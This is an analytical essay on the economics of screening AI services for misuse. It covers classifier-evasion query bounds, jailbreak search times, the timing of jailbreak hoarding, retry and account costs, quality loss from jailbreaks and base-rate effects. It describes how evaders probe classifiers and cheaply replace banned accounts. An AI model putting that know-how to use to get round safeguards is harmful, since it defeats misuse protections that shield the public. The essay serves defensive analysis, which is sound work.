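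A linear classifier, such as a naive Bayes spam filter, adds up weighted features and blocks an item if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features are continuous and each change costs an amount proportional to its size, Lowd and Meek prove that the evader can get as close to the MAC as desired. The best disguise changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. Suppose the score has to fall by 6. Changing one feature lowers it by 3 per unit and costs 2 per unit, for a total cost of 4. Changing another lowers it by 1 per unit and costs 0.5 per unit, for a total cost of 3. No mixture of the two costs less than 3, so the evader needs queries only to find out which feature has the lower total cost.

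Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs, are harder to learn about because the evader cannot change them gradually to find where the decision flips. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-hard. But the evader can find a good disguise without knowing this. If every change is equally bad for the evader, Lowd and Meek prove that a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Their search starts with a disguise that works and gradually reduces the number of changes, and they show that it can always reduce them further if there are more than twice as many as necessary.

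### Query counts in the spam experiment

To test the search, Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters that weight words differently, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled. Each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer did not know the filters' nearly 290,000 features and worked from a list of English words. The search ran 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

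| Word list | Filter | Words changed (median) | Queries (median) | Queries (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
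| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The disguises were better than the theorem guarantees. In more than half of the successful runs, they needed at most 17% more changes than the optimum, and the worst needed 50% more. Using only the 1,000 most common words cut the median number of queries by about a factor of ten but required a few more changes. The naive Bayes filter took longer to defeat because it had fewer words with a large weight.

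The counts leave out runs in which the search could not start because the spammer found no single word that changed the decision. These were 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expect that starting from a different pair of messages would usually solve this. They also say that knowledge of the subject could greatly reduce the number of queries, so the table does not show the minimum needed for evasion.

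### Evading a classifier without mapping it

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends these results to classifiers for which either the blocked items or the permitted ones form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. An anomaly detector that permits everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour is one example. Mapping the boundary of such a set can take exponentially many queries. But an evader who ranks disguises by a weighted sum of the changes they require can find one close to the best with only polynomially many.

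When the blocked set is convex, a simple version of the search needs at most 2DL queries. D is the number of features and L the number of times the search has to narrow the range of possible costs:

L = log₂[log₂(G)/log₂(1 + ε)], rounded up

G is the ratio between the highest and lowest possible values of the MAC at the start, and ε is the excess cost the evader will accept. An evader who knows that the MAC is between 1 and 100, and wants a disguise within 10% of it, has L = 6. With 1,000 features, 12,000 queries are enough, so a screener cannot count on a better-designed convex classifier to require many more. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000. The form of the evader's cost matters more than the classifier's design, because the search can require exponentially many queries if the cost is ordinary straight-line distance.

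These bounds assume that the classifier never changes or randomises, and that the evader knows its features and can submit any combination of them. They also leave out the risk of getting noticed. The paper notes that its search makes the evader's intentions easy to infer, because every query is a variation on the item the evader wants to get past the classifier.

### What an AI service gives away

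A spammer does not normally learn whether a message reached the recipient's inbox, and has to set up a test account with the same email provider to find out. A user of an AI service sees at once whether it answered. Sometimes the user learns more, as when a reply stops partway through or when a developer can tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. A successful query may also give the evader the answer they wanted, whereas a message that reaches a spammer's own test account earns nothing.

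Immediate answers weaken randomised screening in particular. In the earlier example where blocking removes the reward and there is no detection penalty, the screener blocks two-thirds of requests worth 3, which holds evaders to an average of 1. If an evader can resubmit a blocked request and face a new random draw, it passes after three attempts on average and the evader gets the full 3. In general, an evader who keeps trying expects

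R − c_d × π/(1 − π)

where R is the reward, c_d the penalty for each block and π the probability of a block. With a penalty of 4, the screener in that example blocks two-sevenths of requests worth 3, and persistence raises the evader's payoff only from 1 to 1.4. A screener without a meaningful penalty could make one draw for each account and subject and keep to it. The evader would then need a new account for every draw.

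The theorems do not provide a query count for AI services, because a classifier that reads text has no short list of features that an evader can adjust one at a time, and nobody has shown that its blocked requests form a convex set. Timed tests measure the effort more directly. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for some models and 7 hours for others released within six months of them. The testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. At one attempt a minute, seven hours allows 420 attempts, far fewer than the spam search needed, so skilled testers evidently do much better than a generic search.

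### Raising the price of learning

Learning about a classifier is a fixed cost, which the evader can spread over every later use of the disguise. If learning costs K, each use costs W and the disguise works n times, the average cost per use is W + K/n. When getting through is worth g, learning pays only if

n(g − W) > K

Suppose an evader needs 9,000 queries, the lowest median in the spam experiment, and the classifier blocks half of them. If the service closes an account after five blocks and a replacement costs $2, the evader spends $1,800 on 900 accounts. At a profit of $10 per use, the disguise has to work more than 180 times for the evader to come out ahead. A limit of 100 requests a day would stretch the search to 90 days on one account, and the classifier may have changed by then. Without either measure, the evader pays only for the queries.

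These limits depend on the service being able to tell which requests come from the same evader. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, point out that an attacker can spread a harmful task over many independent requests, none of which looks harmful on its own. A classifier that judges each request alone cannot detect the pattern, however accurate it is. Brown and colleagues therefore built benchmarks for defences that keep a record of earlier requests.

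*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) extends this memory across accounts. Its monitor groups each new request with similar ones from all users, and a second monitor then checks whether the group looks like a coordinated attack. Standard monitors perform poorly when the evidence is spread over many accounts. This one caught more of these attacks and added little delay for most users, although the slowest 1% of requests took noticeably longer. The same method should work against probing, because an evader's trial requests resemble one another. But honest users with a common interest also send similar requests, so the monitor has to distinguish coordinated probing from a popular subject.

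### Hiding the reason for a block

A screener can also make each query less informative by hiding the classifier's score. If a linear classifier with 1,000 features revealed its score, an evader could learn every weight from 1,001 queries by changing one feature at a time. With only yes-or-no answers and continuous features, each weight might take ten queries, for a total of about 10,000, so hiding the score slows the search but does not prevent it. Hiding the score helps more when the features are also yes-or-no, because learning the weights is then NP-hard unless the score is visible.

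Explanations in words raise a similar problem, because telling users which part of a request caused a block helps evaders disguise that part as well as helping honest users clarify it. As in strategic classification, a threshold can separate the two groups only if the initial gap between their scores is larger than the extra amount by which evaders can lower theirs.

Suppose evaders' scores start 0.1 higher than honest users' scores. With explanations, evaders can lower their scores by 0.25 and honest users by 0.2, so a threshold can still separate the two groups. Without explanations, evaders can lower theirs by 0.2 through probing, but honest users manage only 0.05, and no threshold can separate them. Withholding explanations therefore helps only if it limits evaders more than honest users. That seems unlikely when retries are easy, because evaders have a stronger reason to keep trying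 than someone with an ordinary question. Account limits make withholding explanations more useful because they reduce how much an evader can learn by retrying.

### Conversations as a sequential game

An evader who talks to an AI model can use each reply to choose the next message. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model such a conversation as a game with several rounds. In each round the defender commits to a response, which the attacker sees before replying. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender -1, and any other outcome gives both 0. Working backwards from the last round gives the best move at every point. A partial answer that is harmless now may be a mistake if it leads to a jailbreak later.

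There are too many possible conversations to solve this game, so Han and Zhu use a search program to explore some of them. Their defence stores requests that have led to a jailbreak, simulates what an attacker might try next, and blocks anything too similar to a known or simulated jailbreak. The table shows the average number of jailbreaks against DeepSeek-V3 by the stronger of two simulated attackers.

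| Rounds | Without the defence | With the defence | Per 100 rounds, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 19.7 |

The defence halves the number of jailbreaks at 200 rounds. The attacker's success rate still almost doubles as the number of rounds rises from 50 to 200, although Han and Zhu say that the defence leaves the attacker with diminishing returns. On three other models, the defence reduces jailbreaks at 100 rounds by about 20% to 42%.

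Han and Zhu also describe the result as a local equilibrium, in which the attacker cannot gain by varying a blocked request. But their definition limits only the average success rate of nearby variations, so it guarantees little against an attacker who can keep trying. If 1% of the variations work, the average is close to zero, yet an attacker who tries 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works.

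The game does not penalise the defender for blocking, so a defender who refused every request would play it perfectly. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defence does not harm general usability, but they did not test it on honest users. The defence also has to recognise a successful jailbreak before it can store one, and a service that can recognise one could withhold the answer. The simulated attackers were not designed to get around the memory. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences should be tested against attackers who adapt to them specifically. Until someone runs such tests, the experiment mainly supports considering a conversation as a whole.

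### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

An evader who has found a jailbreak still has to decide when to use it. Using it now risks revealing it to the provider, but a later AI model may give more valuable help. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from 2026, describes this choice with two numbers. The half-life h is the time after which the jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working, and t is the time in which AI capabilities double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the value of misuse. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting d months is

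U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + d/t = h/(t ln 2), so the best delay is

d* = h/ln 2 − t, or zero if this is negative

The essay sets t at 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research organisation METR of how fast the length of tasks AI models can complete is growing. The table applies that value to several half-lives.

| Half-life (months) | Best delay (months) | Chance that it still works | Expected value (now = 1) |
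|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 | 13.0 | 47% | 1.90 |
| 24 | 30.3 | 42% | 3.35 |

If a jailbreak's half-life is six months, the best delay is 4.4 months, but waiting that long adds only 22% to the jailbreak's value. Peters (2025) estimated in *extending cyber task horizons* that the doubling time for offensive cybersecurity tasks is roughly five months, which shortens the best delay to 3.7 months. Impatience has a larger effect. If evaders also value a gain a year from now half as much as one today, the jailbreak's effective half-life falls to four months. The best delay is then 1.5 months, and waiting adds just 4%.

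The assumption about value matters even more. If the value of misuse doubles with each doubling of capabilities, the expected value becomes

U(d) = 2^(d/t − d/h)

If the half-life h is longer than the doubling time t, waiting longer is always better, and if h is shorter than t, the evader does best to use the jailbreak immediately. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the evader would wait forever if the half-life were 6 months, but would not wait at all with the effective half-life of four months. The essay acknowledges that value could grow faster than it assumes or level off, so its delays are better read as showing that waiting can benefit the evader than as forecasts.

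If evaders reason this way, observed attacks are a biased sample. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, evaders would immediately use jailbreaks with a half-life below about three months and save the more durable ones. A provider would mostly see attacks that were about to stop working anyway, and could overestimate its safeguards. Testers paid to report what they find have no reason to save jailbreaks for later, so their results do not have this particular bias.

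The essay has no data on hoarding, but argues by analogy with undisclosed software flaws that some well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be stockpiling jailbreaks. Other skilled attackers may not bother with jailbreaks while AI models are too weak to be useful to them. A shortage of strong attacks could therefore reflect hoarding, lack of interest, or safeguards that work.

Nobody seems to have measured the half-life of a jailbreak either, but providers have some influence over it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. If better reporting cut the half-life from six months to three, the best delay in the linear model would fall from 4.4 months to about a day.

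### When faster retraining backfires

Retraining shortens the useful life of what evaders have learned, if the new classifier differs from the old one in the places they exploit. In the earlier cost condition, this lowers n, the number of uses over which evaders can spread the cost of learning. That is a good reason to retrain often, but *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) presents a model in which quick adaptation can hurt the screener.

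In one example, a population of banks lends to qualified and unqualified applicants. Moderate banks accept every qualified applicant but cannot detect faked applications. Strict banks reject fakes, but also reject qualified applicants who have not paid to improve their applications. For unqualified applicants, faking an application costs 1 and genuinely improving costs 5, while a loan is worth 50 to any applicant. Strategies that earn more than average spread through each group.

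When 85% of applicants are qualified and a bank gains 20 from a good loan and loses 50 from a bad one, the population can settle into either of two states. In one, all banks are strict and every qualified applicant pays to adapt. In the other, all banks are moderate and no qualified applicant adapts. Unqualified applicants fake in both states, and every fake succeeds in the moderate one. When banks and applicants adjust their strategies at the same speed, 30% of starting points lead to the moderate state. When banks adjust five times faster than applicants, 52% do.

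How quickly banks react to lost customers affects which end state the population reaches, but not which end states are possible. If every unqualified applicant fakes, moderate banks earn more than strict ones as long as at least 44% of qualified applicants have not adapted. Banks that react quickly become moderate before those applicants have adapted. Once fewer than one bank in ten is strict, adapting is no longer worthwhile, and the banks cannot return to being strict. Slower banks stay strict for longer, so qualified applicants adapt first and strictness stops driving them away. A misuse screener who relaxes a threshold whenever false alarms accumulate could make a similar mistake, although honest users would benefit.

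Couto and colleagues note the opposite result in a 2021 model by Zrnic and colleagues, where faster updates reduced the risk for both sides. They suggest that the results may differ because the newer model has many competing institutions instead of one. A company that retrains its own classifier is closer to the single decision-maker in the 2021 model, and the banks in the newer model switch between two fixed rules instead of learning from new data. The newer result is therefore more a warning about reacting quickly to complaints than an argument against regular retraining.

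In another version of the model, strict banks tell rejected applicants how to qualify. From most starting points, all unqualified applicants then genuinely improve instead of faking, though qualified ones still have to pay to adapt. This version assumes that strict banks can detect fakes even after explaining their criteria. A misuse screener often can't, because an evader would invent the same details that would clear an honest security tester.

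## How the costs of AI misuse differ from those of spam

In the Ling-Spam experiment, Domingos and colleagues assumed values for the spammer's gains and costs. Whether such a game applies to AI services depends on the real values, which vary with the kind of misuse. Mass fraud, in which someone wants thousands of scam messages or fake reviews that are each worth little, resembles spam in most respects. Rare catastrophic misuse has little in common with spam. Someone planning a biological attack, for example, needs a few answers, each worth a great deal.

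| | Spam | Mass fraud with AI | Rare catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one success | Far below a cent | Low | Very high |
| Successes needed | Millions | Many, each useful alone | Few, often building on each other |
| Harm of one miss | A moment's annoyance | Part of a victim's loss | Possibly many deaths |
| Loss from disguise | A weaker sales pitch | Less convincing text | Wrong or incomplete answers |
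| Outside option | Other people's mailboxes | A weaker model may do | Other models may lack the capability |
| Base rate | High | Uncertain | Very low |

### What one success is worth

Spam is the only one of the three whose finances are well documented. In March and April 2008, researchers infiltrated part of the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, while it was advertising an online pharmacy. They redirected the links in almost 350 million messages to a harmless copy of the shop. In 26 days, 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages. Their orders came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages.

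Other spammers charged almost $80 to send a million messages, ten times what the same number of Storm's messages brought in. Storm's operators probably made money only because they owned the network. This was one campaign with only 28 sales, so its exact figures may not apply to other spam. But with margins like these, a filter can ruin the business without catching everything, since an extra cost of a thousandth of a cent per message would have exceeded the revenue.

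Fake engagement on social media sells for more. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) cites earlier research in which about $10 bought 200 fake comments, or five cents each. If an evader needs a separate AI answer for every comment, each answer has to cost less than five cents, but an evader who can turn one answer into a template for thousands of messages can pay much more for it.

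Help with a catastrophic attack has no such price, but the number of successes an evader needs is easier to discuss. An attack may take several steps, and the evader may need help with all of them. If a plan requires ten answers and each request has a 90% chance of passing, an evader who gets one try at each has a 35% chance of obtaining all ten. An evader who can retry needs about 11 requests on average. Anthropic considers a jailbreak more severe if it works on many different tasks, partly because it is then more likely to cover every step.

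### The harm of a miss and of a false alarm

In the spam game, a false alarm was 10 to 1,000 times as bad as a missed spam message. For catastrophic misuse, a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the screener should block even requests that are 99.8% likely to be benign.

A single false alarm also tends to do less harm at an AI service than in email. The recipient of a lost email may never learn that it existed, whereas an AI user sees the refusal at once and can rephrase the request or use a weaker model. But the same people get blocked repeatedly. Anthropic expects Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing and exploit development, which it describes as part of the daily work of security professionals. The classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

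Some of the harm F from a false alarm falls on people who never used the service, because a flaw that a blocked defender fails to find stays open to attackers. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers from finding and responsibly disclosing flaws. F should therefore include the lost security as well as the user's lost time, and a screener that counts only complaints will underestimate it.

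For mass fraud, the harm M from a miss is closer to the loss from an ordinary crime, so the threshold should be closer to a spam filter's, which is a good reason to screen for fraud separately. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or another cyber element.

### The quality lost through disguise

A spammer who replaces words with synonyms ends up with a weaker advertisement. An evader who uses a jailbreak may likewise get a worse answer, but it's hard to measure how much worse, because few people can grade instructions for a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse questions with known answers, in biology and mathematics. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were still right. The loss is

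τ = (accuracy without restrictions − accuracy after the jailbreak)/(accuracy without restrictions)

The second accuracy covers only the questions the jailbroken model answered, so τ measures the quality of the answers rather than how often the jailbreak worked.

The most damaging jailbreak removed 92% of the model's accuracy. On one test of school mathematics, a 91% loss would reduce a model's score from 94% to about 8%. Other jailbreaks caused almost no loss, and a jailbreak's success rate did not clearly indicate how much quality it preserved. Against the existing safety training of Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks succeeded more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

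Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found instead that more capable models lost less. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, most of them about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at maximum effort, lost 7.7%.

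The two experiments used different models and jailbreaks. Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards, while the eight in the earlier experiment came largely from published research. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined evader would. Their figures are probably the better guide to how much quality a skilled evader loses with a current model. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of quality when arguing that a model is safe.

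An average over jailbreaks includes many that a real evader would not use. Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each jailbreak got past Anthropic's deployed classifier, using 25 harmful biology requests. Most almost never got past it, however much they degraded the model's output. Some of the more elaborate ones succeeded 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The strongest, an automated attack, succeeded 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. These rates are rough because they come from only 25 requests, but the gap between the strongest jailbreak and the rest is large.

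The automated attack is also a problem for the shifted-threshold model, which assumes that the evader must give something up for every further reduction in the suspicion score. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, versions of the attack that scored lower on the classifier lost no more quality than versions that scored higher. If the evader can lower the score without giving anything up, they can do so without limit, and the screener cannot restore the separation by lowering the threshold. The evader's main cost is then the effort of finding the attack.

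Small losses may matter more in long tasks. If ten steps each depend on the one before, a 7.7% loss at every step reduces the chance of getting all ten right by 55%, and a 2% loss reduces it by 18%. In a preliminary test on a task the model had to do by itself, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. They suggest that errors compound, though they did not test this directly. An evader who can recognise a wrong answer can ask again, so the loss most affects people who lack the expertise to check.

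### The cost of trying again

After a block, an evader can usually make another attempt. Let each try cost k in time and fees, let q be the probability that the screener catches it, and let c_d be the detection penalty. If tries are independent, a success takes 1/(1 − q) of them on average. Each one costs k plus an expected penalty of q × c_d, so the expected cost per success is

(k + q × c_d)/(1 − q)

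The table uses a cost of $0.10 per try.

| Share of tries caught | Tries per success | Cost per success, no penalty | Cost per success, $5 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $0.20 | $5.20 |
| 95% | 20 | $2 | $97 |
| 99% | 100 | $10 | $505 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $100 | $5,095 |

When the screener catches 95% of attempts, a $5 penalty for each caught attempt raises the average cost of a success from $2 to $97. Without a penalty, the screener would have to catch about 99.9% of attempts to raise the cost that high. Making accounts moderately expensive is much easier than improving a classifier by that amount.

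Even at $2 per answer, someone selling comments for five cents each can't make a profit unless each answer yields more than 40 comments. Someone who needs ten answers for a catastrophic attack would pay $970 at the higher price of $97 per answer, which is unlikely to change their plans. The same classifier and penalty can therefore stop mass fraud but do almost nothing about rarer, more serious misuse.

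Spam filters reached very high values of q years ago. In 2008, only about one Storm pharmacy message in 14,600 reached the inbox of a Gmail test account. At the going rate of $80 per million messages, a sender would have paid about $1.17 for each one that reached the inbox, even with no penalty. Storm's operators must have had far lower costs, or they would have stopped sending.

Tries are rarely independent, and this can raise or lower the cost per success. Some requests are harder to disguise than others. If half of an evader's requests have a q of 0.91 and the other half a q of 0.99, the average q is still 0.95, but the average cost per success without a penalty is $5.56 instead of $2, with most of it coming from the harder half. If a classifier always blocks a particular request, retrying it is useless.

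Learning from a success lowers the evader's later costs. If the first success costs $97 and reveals a disguise that the screener then catches only 10% of the time, each later success costs $0.67. Ten successes then cost $103 instead of $970. The formula therefore estimates the cost of a first success better than the cost of a whole campaign.

### What an account costs

The detection penalty is at least the cost of replacing what the evader lost, which for Storm was a hijacked computer. A widely used blacklist included 81% of the computers whose activity the researchers could follow. Of those listed only after they had received their orders, half were listed within 90 minutes. But losing a computer hardly mattered, because Storm could recruit thousands of new ones a day.

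An evader caught by an AI service loses an account. Many online services ask new users to enter a code sent to a phone number, and vendors sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge published their average prices by country for the year to July 2025. The last column of the table shows the result of the retry formula at these prices, assuming that 95% of tries are detected, each try costs $0.10, and the only penalty is the price of a new verification.

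| Country | Price of a verification | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $3.52 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $3.90 |
| United States | $0.26 | $6.94 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $63.56 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $95.67 |

A Japanese number costs almost the $5 in the earlier example, but an evader will buy a Russian or British one instead if the service accepts it. Some purchases also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If the buyer has to pay for failures, a $0.26 verification that works 21% of the time costs an average of $1.24 per success.

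These prices are for accounts on social media, shopping and similar platforms, so they are only a rough guide to what AI accounts cost. They also rise with demand. In the 30 days before national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. An AI service that banned many more accounts might therefore push up the price of replacing them.

Evaders can also save money by sharing. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, analyse cases where one resource, such as a phone number, supports several accounts. If a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account also costs c by itself, then g accounts cost

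K × (g/m, rounded up) + g × c

Suppose a phone number costs $4 (K) and can verify five accounts (m), and each account costs another $1 (c). An evader who buys a number for every account pays $5 per account, but one who shares numbers pays $1.80. In the retry example, sharing numbers lowers the cost per success from $97 to about $36. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues calculate that assuming one number per account overstates the evader's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

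Raising the price of a phone number is a poor remedy. If the price K doubles to $8, an honest user with one account pays $4 more, while an evader pays only $0.80 more per account. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number works better because it removes the evader's saving without charging honest users more. Maleki and colleagues show how to calculate the highest limit that does so.

A service can also make sharing risky by banning every account on a number as soon as it flags one of them. The evader in the example would then lose a $9 set of five accounts on the first detection. The cost per success would rise to $173, making separate numbers the better choice again. But family members or colleagues who share a number could lose their accounts for something they didn't do.

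Resellers may bring the price down further. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, about companies that copy Claude by training their own models on its answers, describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that resellers use fake sign-ups and stolen accounts to sell subscriptions at discounts of 70% to 90%. The security company eSentire found an advertisement for shared access to a ChatGPT Plus account at $6.99 a month.

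Access sold by the token is also cheap. Poison Claude, a service described in The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access*, charges 5% to 15% of the official price and advertises that it exploits free credits for new cloud accounts. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* mentions Claude tokens at 10% of the usual price. Security companies have an interest in drawing attention to this market, and buyers may not get the advertised model. Still, the prices suggest that bans have not made ordinary access expensive.

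A customer of such a service loses little from a ban, because the reseller replaces the account. If the account was stolen, its honest owner is the one banned. But the customer has to trust the reseller, and the reseller at Poison Claude can read every prompt. This should worry someone planning an attack, though it may not bother someone writing fake reviews.

None of these prices is for an account that has passed an identity check. The Gray Market article mentions people who supply biometric data, so such checks probably raise the price of an account without making it impossible to buy one. For the most serious misuse, the larger penalty may be an investigation. If an investigation is as bad for the evader as losing $10,000, the cost per success at 95% detection is about $190,000. The penalty is that large only if the service can connect the account to a person.

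### What evaders can get elsewhere

A spammer whose message Gmail blocks can write to other people, but has no other way into that mailbox. An AI user who meets a refusal can take the same question to another model. This outside option reduces what the evader gains by passing the screen. If a full-quality answer is worth R and the best alternative is worth R₀, getting past the screen is worthwhile only when

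(1 − τ) × R − R₀ > (k + q × c_d)/(1 − q)

If an answer is worth $1,000 to an evader and the alternative is worth $800, a jailbroken answer that loses 7.7% of the quality is worth $123 more than the alternative. Each success costs $97, so the evader comes out $26 ahead. Raising the penalty from $5 to $6.50 would make the alternative more attractive. If the jailbreak loses 33% of the quality, the alternative is better even when accounts are free.

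Evaders are easier to deter when they have a good alternative model, but deterring them then prevents less harm. Screening prevents only the difference between the harm an evader would do with the screened model and the harm the same person would do with another one. When the other model is just as good, this difference, M, falls to zero, and every false alarm is a loss that no prevented harm offsets.

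Anthropic built this comparison into a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it published in July 2026. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that matter little, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
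- how easily someone who knows it can turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker can find out about it.

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic may raise the level given by the sum, for example when a flaw has no quick fix, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak producing the same answer today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

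On this scale, wrong answers also reduce the capability gain. If a jailbreak produces many candidate exploits and only an expert can tell which ones work, the attacker still has to supply much of the expertise. This is a cruder version of the quality loss τ, but testers can judge it for real attacks, which have no answer key.

A screener has to repeat the comparison as the available tools change. Open models, which anyone can download and run without a screen, matter most because their developers can't withdraw them once people have copies. Strict screening of a capability remains useful from when a closed model acquires it until an open model matches it. The general lag on benchmarks is a poor estimate of this period, because an open model might catch up early on writing scams and late on finding difficult software flaws.

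Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its classifiers, which it wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, while allowing it to find and fix those that many can. The rule would block less as other models improve, but it requires Anthropic to keep testing what they can do. Applied to fraud, the rule would leave little for a frontier developer to prevent, because an older model may already write convincing messages.

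### When few flags are right

The remaining difference is the base rate. About 16.6% of the messages in Ling-Spam are spam, so even an ordinary classifier is right about most of what it flags. The table shows how a classifier that catches 95% of malicious requests and flags 0.1% of benign ones would perform on a million requests.

| Share that is malicious | Malicious requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Flags that are right |
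|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6% | 157,700 | 834 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 990 | 90.6% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, but the number of malicious requests falls. If one request in 100,000 is malicious, about one flag in 106 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct at that base rate, the classifier would have to cut its false alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.001% without missing any more misuse.

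Whether one correct flag in 106 is good enough depends on what the screener does with a flag. Blocking flagged requests automatically is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for a biological weapon but not for a spam message. Human review at $5 per flag would cost about $530 for every malicious request found. Banning accounts after a single flag would punish 105 honest users for each evader.

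A second classifier can help. If it catches 95% of the malicious requests that reach it and flags only 1% of the benign ones, a reviewer will see nine malicious and ten benign requests from the million in the last row. The gain is smaller if both classifiers make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a legitimate question about a dangerous virus.

Retries also raise the base rate of malicious requests. An evader who faces 95% detection sends an average of 20 requests for every success. If one request in 100,000 would be malicious without retries, the share rises to about 20 in 100,000, and one flag in six is correct. Deterrence lowers the base rate, so a screen that successfully deters misuse can have a smaller share of correct flags as a result.

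Combining different kinds of misuse in one figure can hide this. If one request in 1,000 is an attempt at fraud and one in 100,000 is part of a catastrophic plan, about 49% of the same classifier's flags will be correct, and almost all of those will concern fraud. Only about one flag in 206 will involve a catastrophic plan, so a team that reviews flags in the order they arrive will spend nearly all its time on other flags.

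## What a screener can see, and what users can prove

When misuse is very rare, even a good classifier's flags are mostly false alarms. A screener can reduce the share of false alarms by looking beyond a request's text to the surrounding requests, the account and the person. This evidence ranges from trivial to very hard for an evader to change.

### Features ranked by the cost of changing them

The table lists features from easiest to hardest to change. The order is a judgement, but the prices of phone verifications and resold accounts give some idea of the costs in the middle rows.

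| Feature | How an evader changes it | Cost to the evader | Do honest users differ from evaders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Types a different sentence | None | Only until evaders copy them |
| Wording | Rephrases and tries again | Minutes or hours, sometimes a worse answer | Somewhat |
| Payment | Uses another card or a reseller | Often a few dollars | Slightly |
| Sequence of requests | Spreads the work out | Planning and extra accounts | Most do, but professionals may not |
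| Account history | Waits, or takes over an old account | Weeks, or the price of a stolen account | Somewhat |
| Identity | Forges, borrows or steals one | High, with a risk of investigation | Yes, if the check is sound |
| The task itself | Asks for something else | Everything the evader wanted | Not for dual-use work |

A feature is useful to the screener only if it is hard to change and differs between honest users and evaders. The task is the hardest feature to change, because someone who wants an exploit has to ask for one in some form. But professional testers ask for the same thing, so the task doesn't distinguish them from evaders. Identity is the only feature near the bottom of the table that might meet both conditions.

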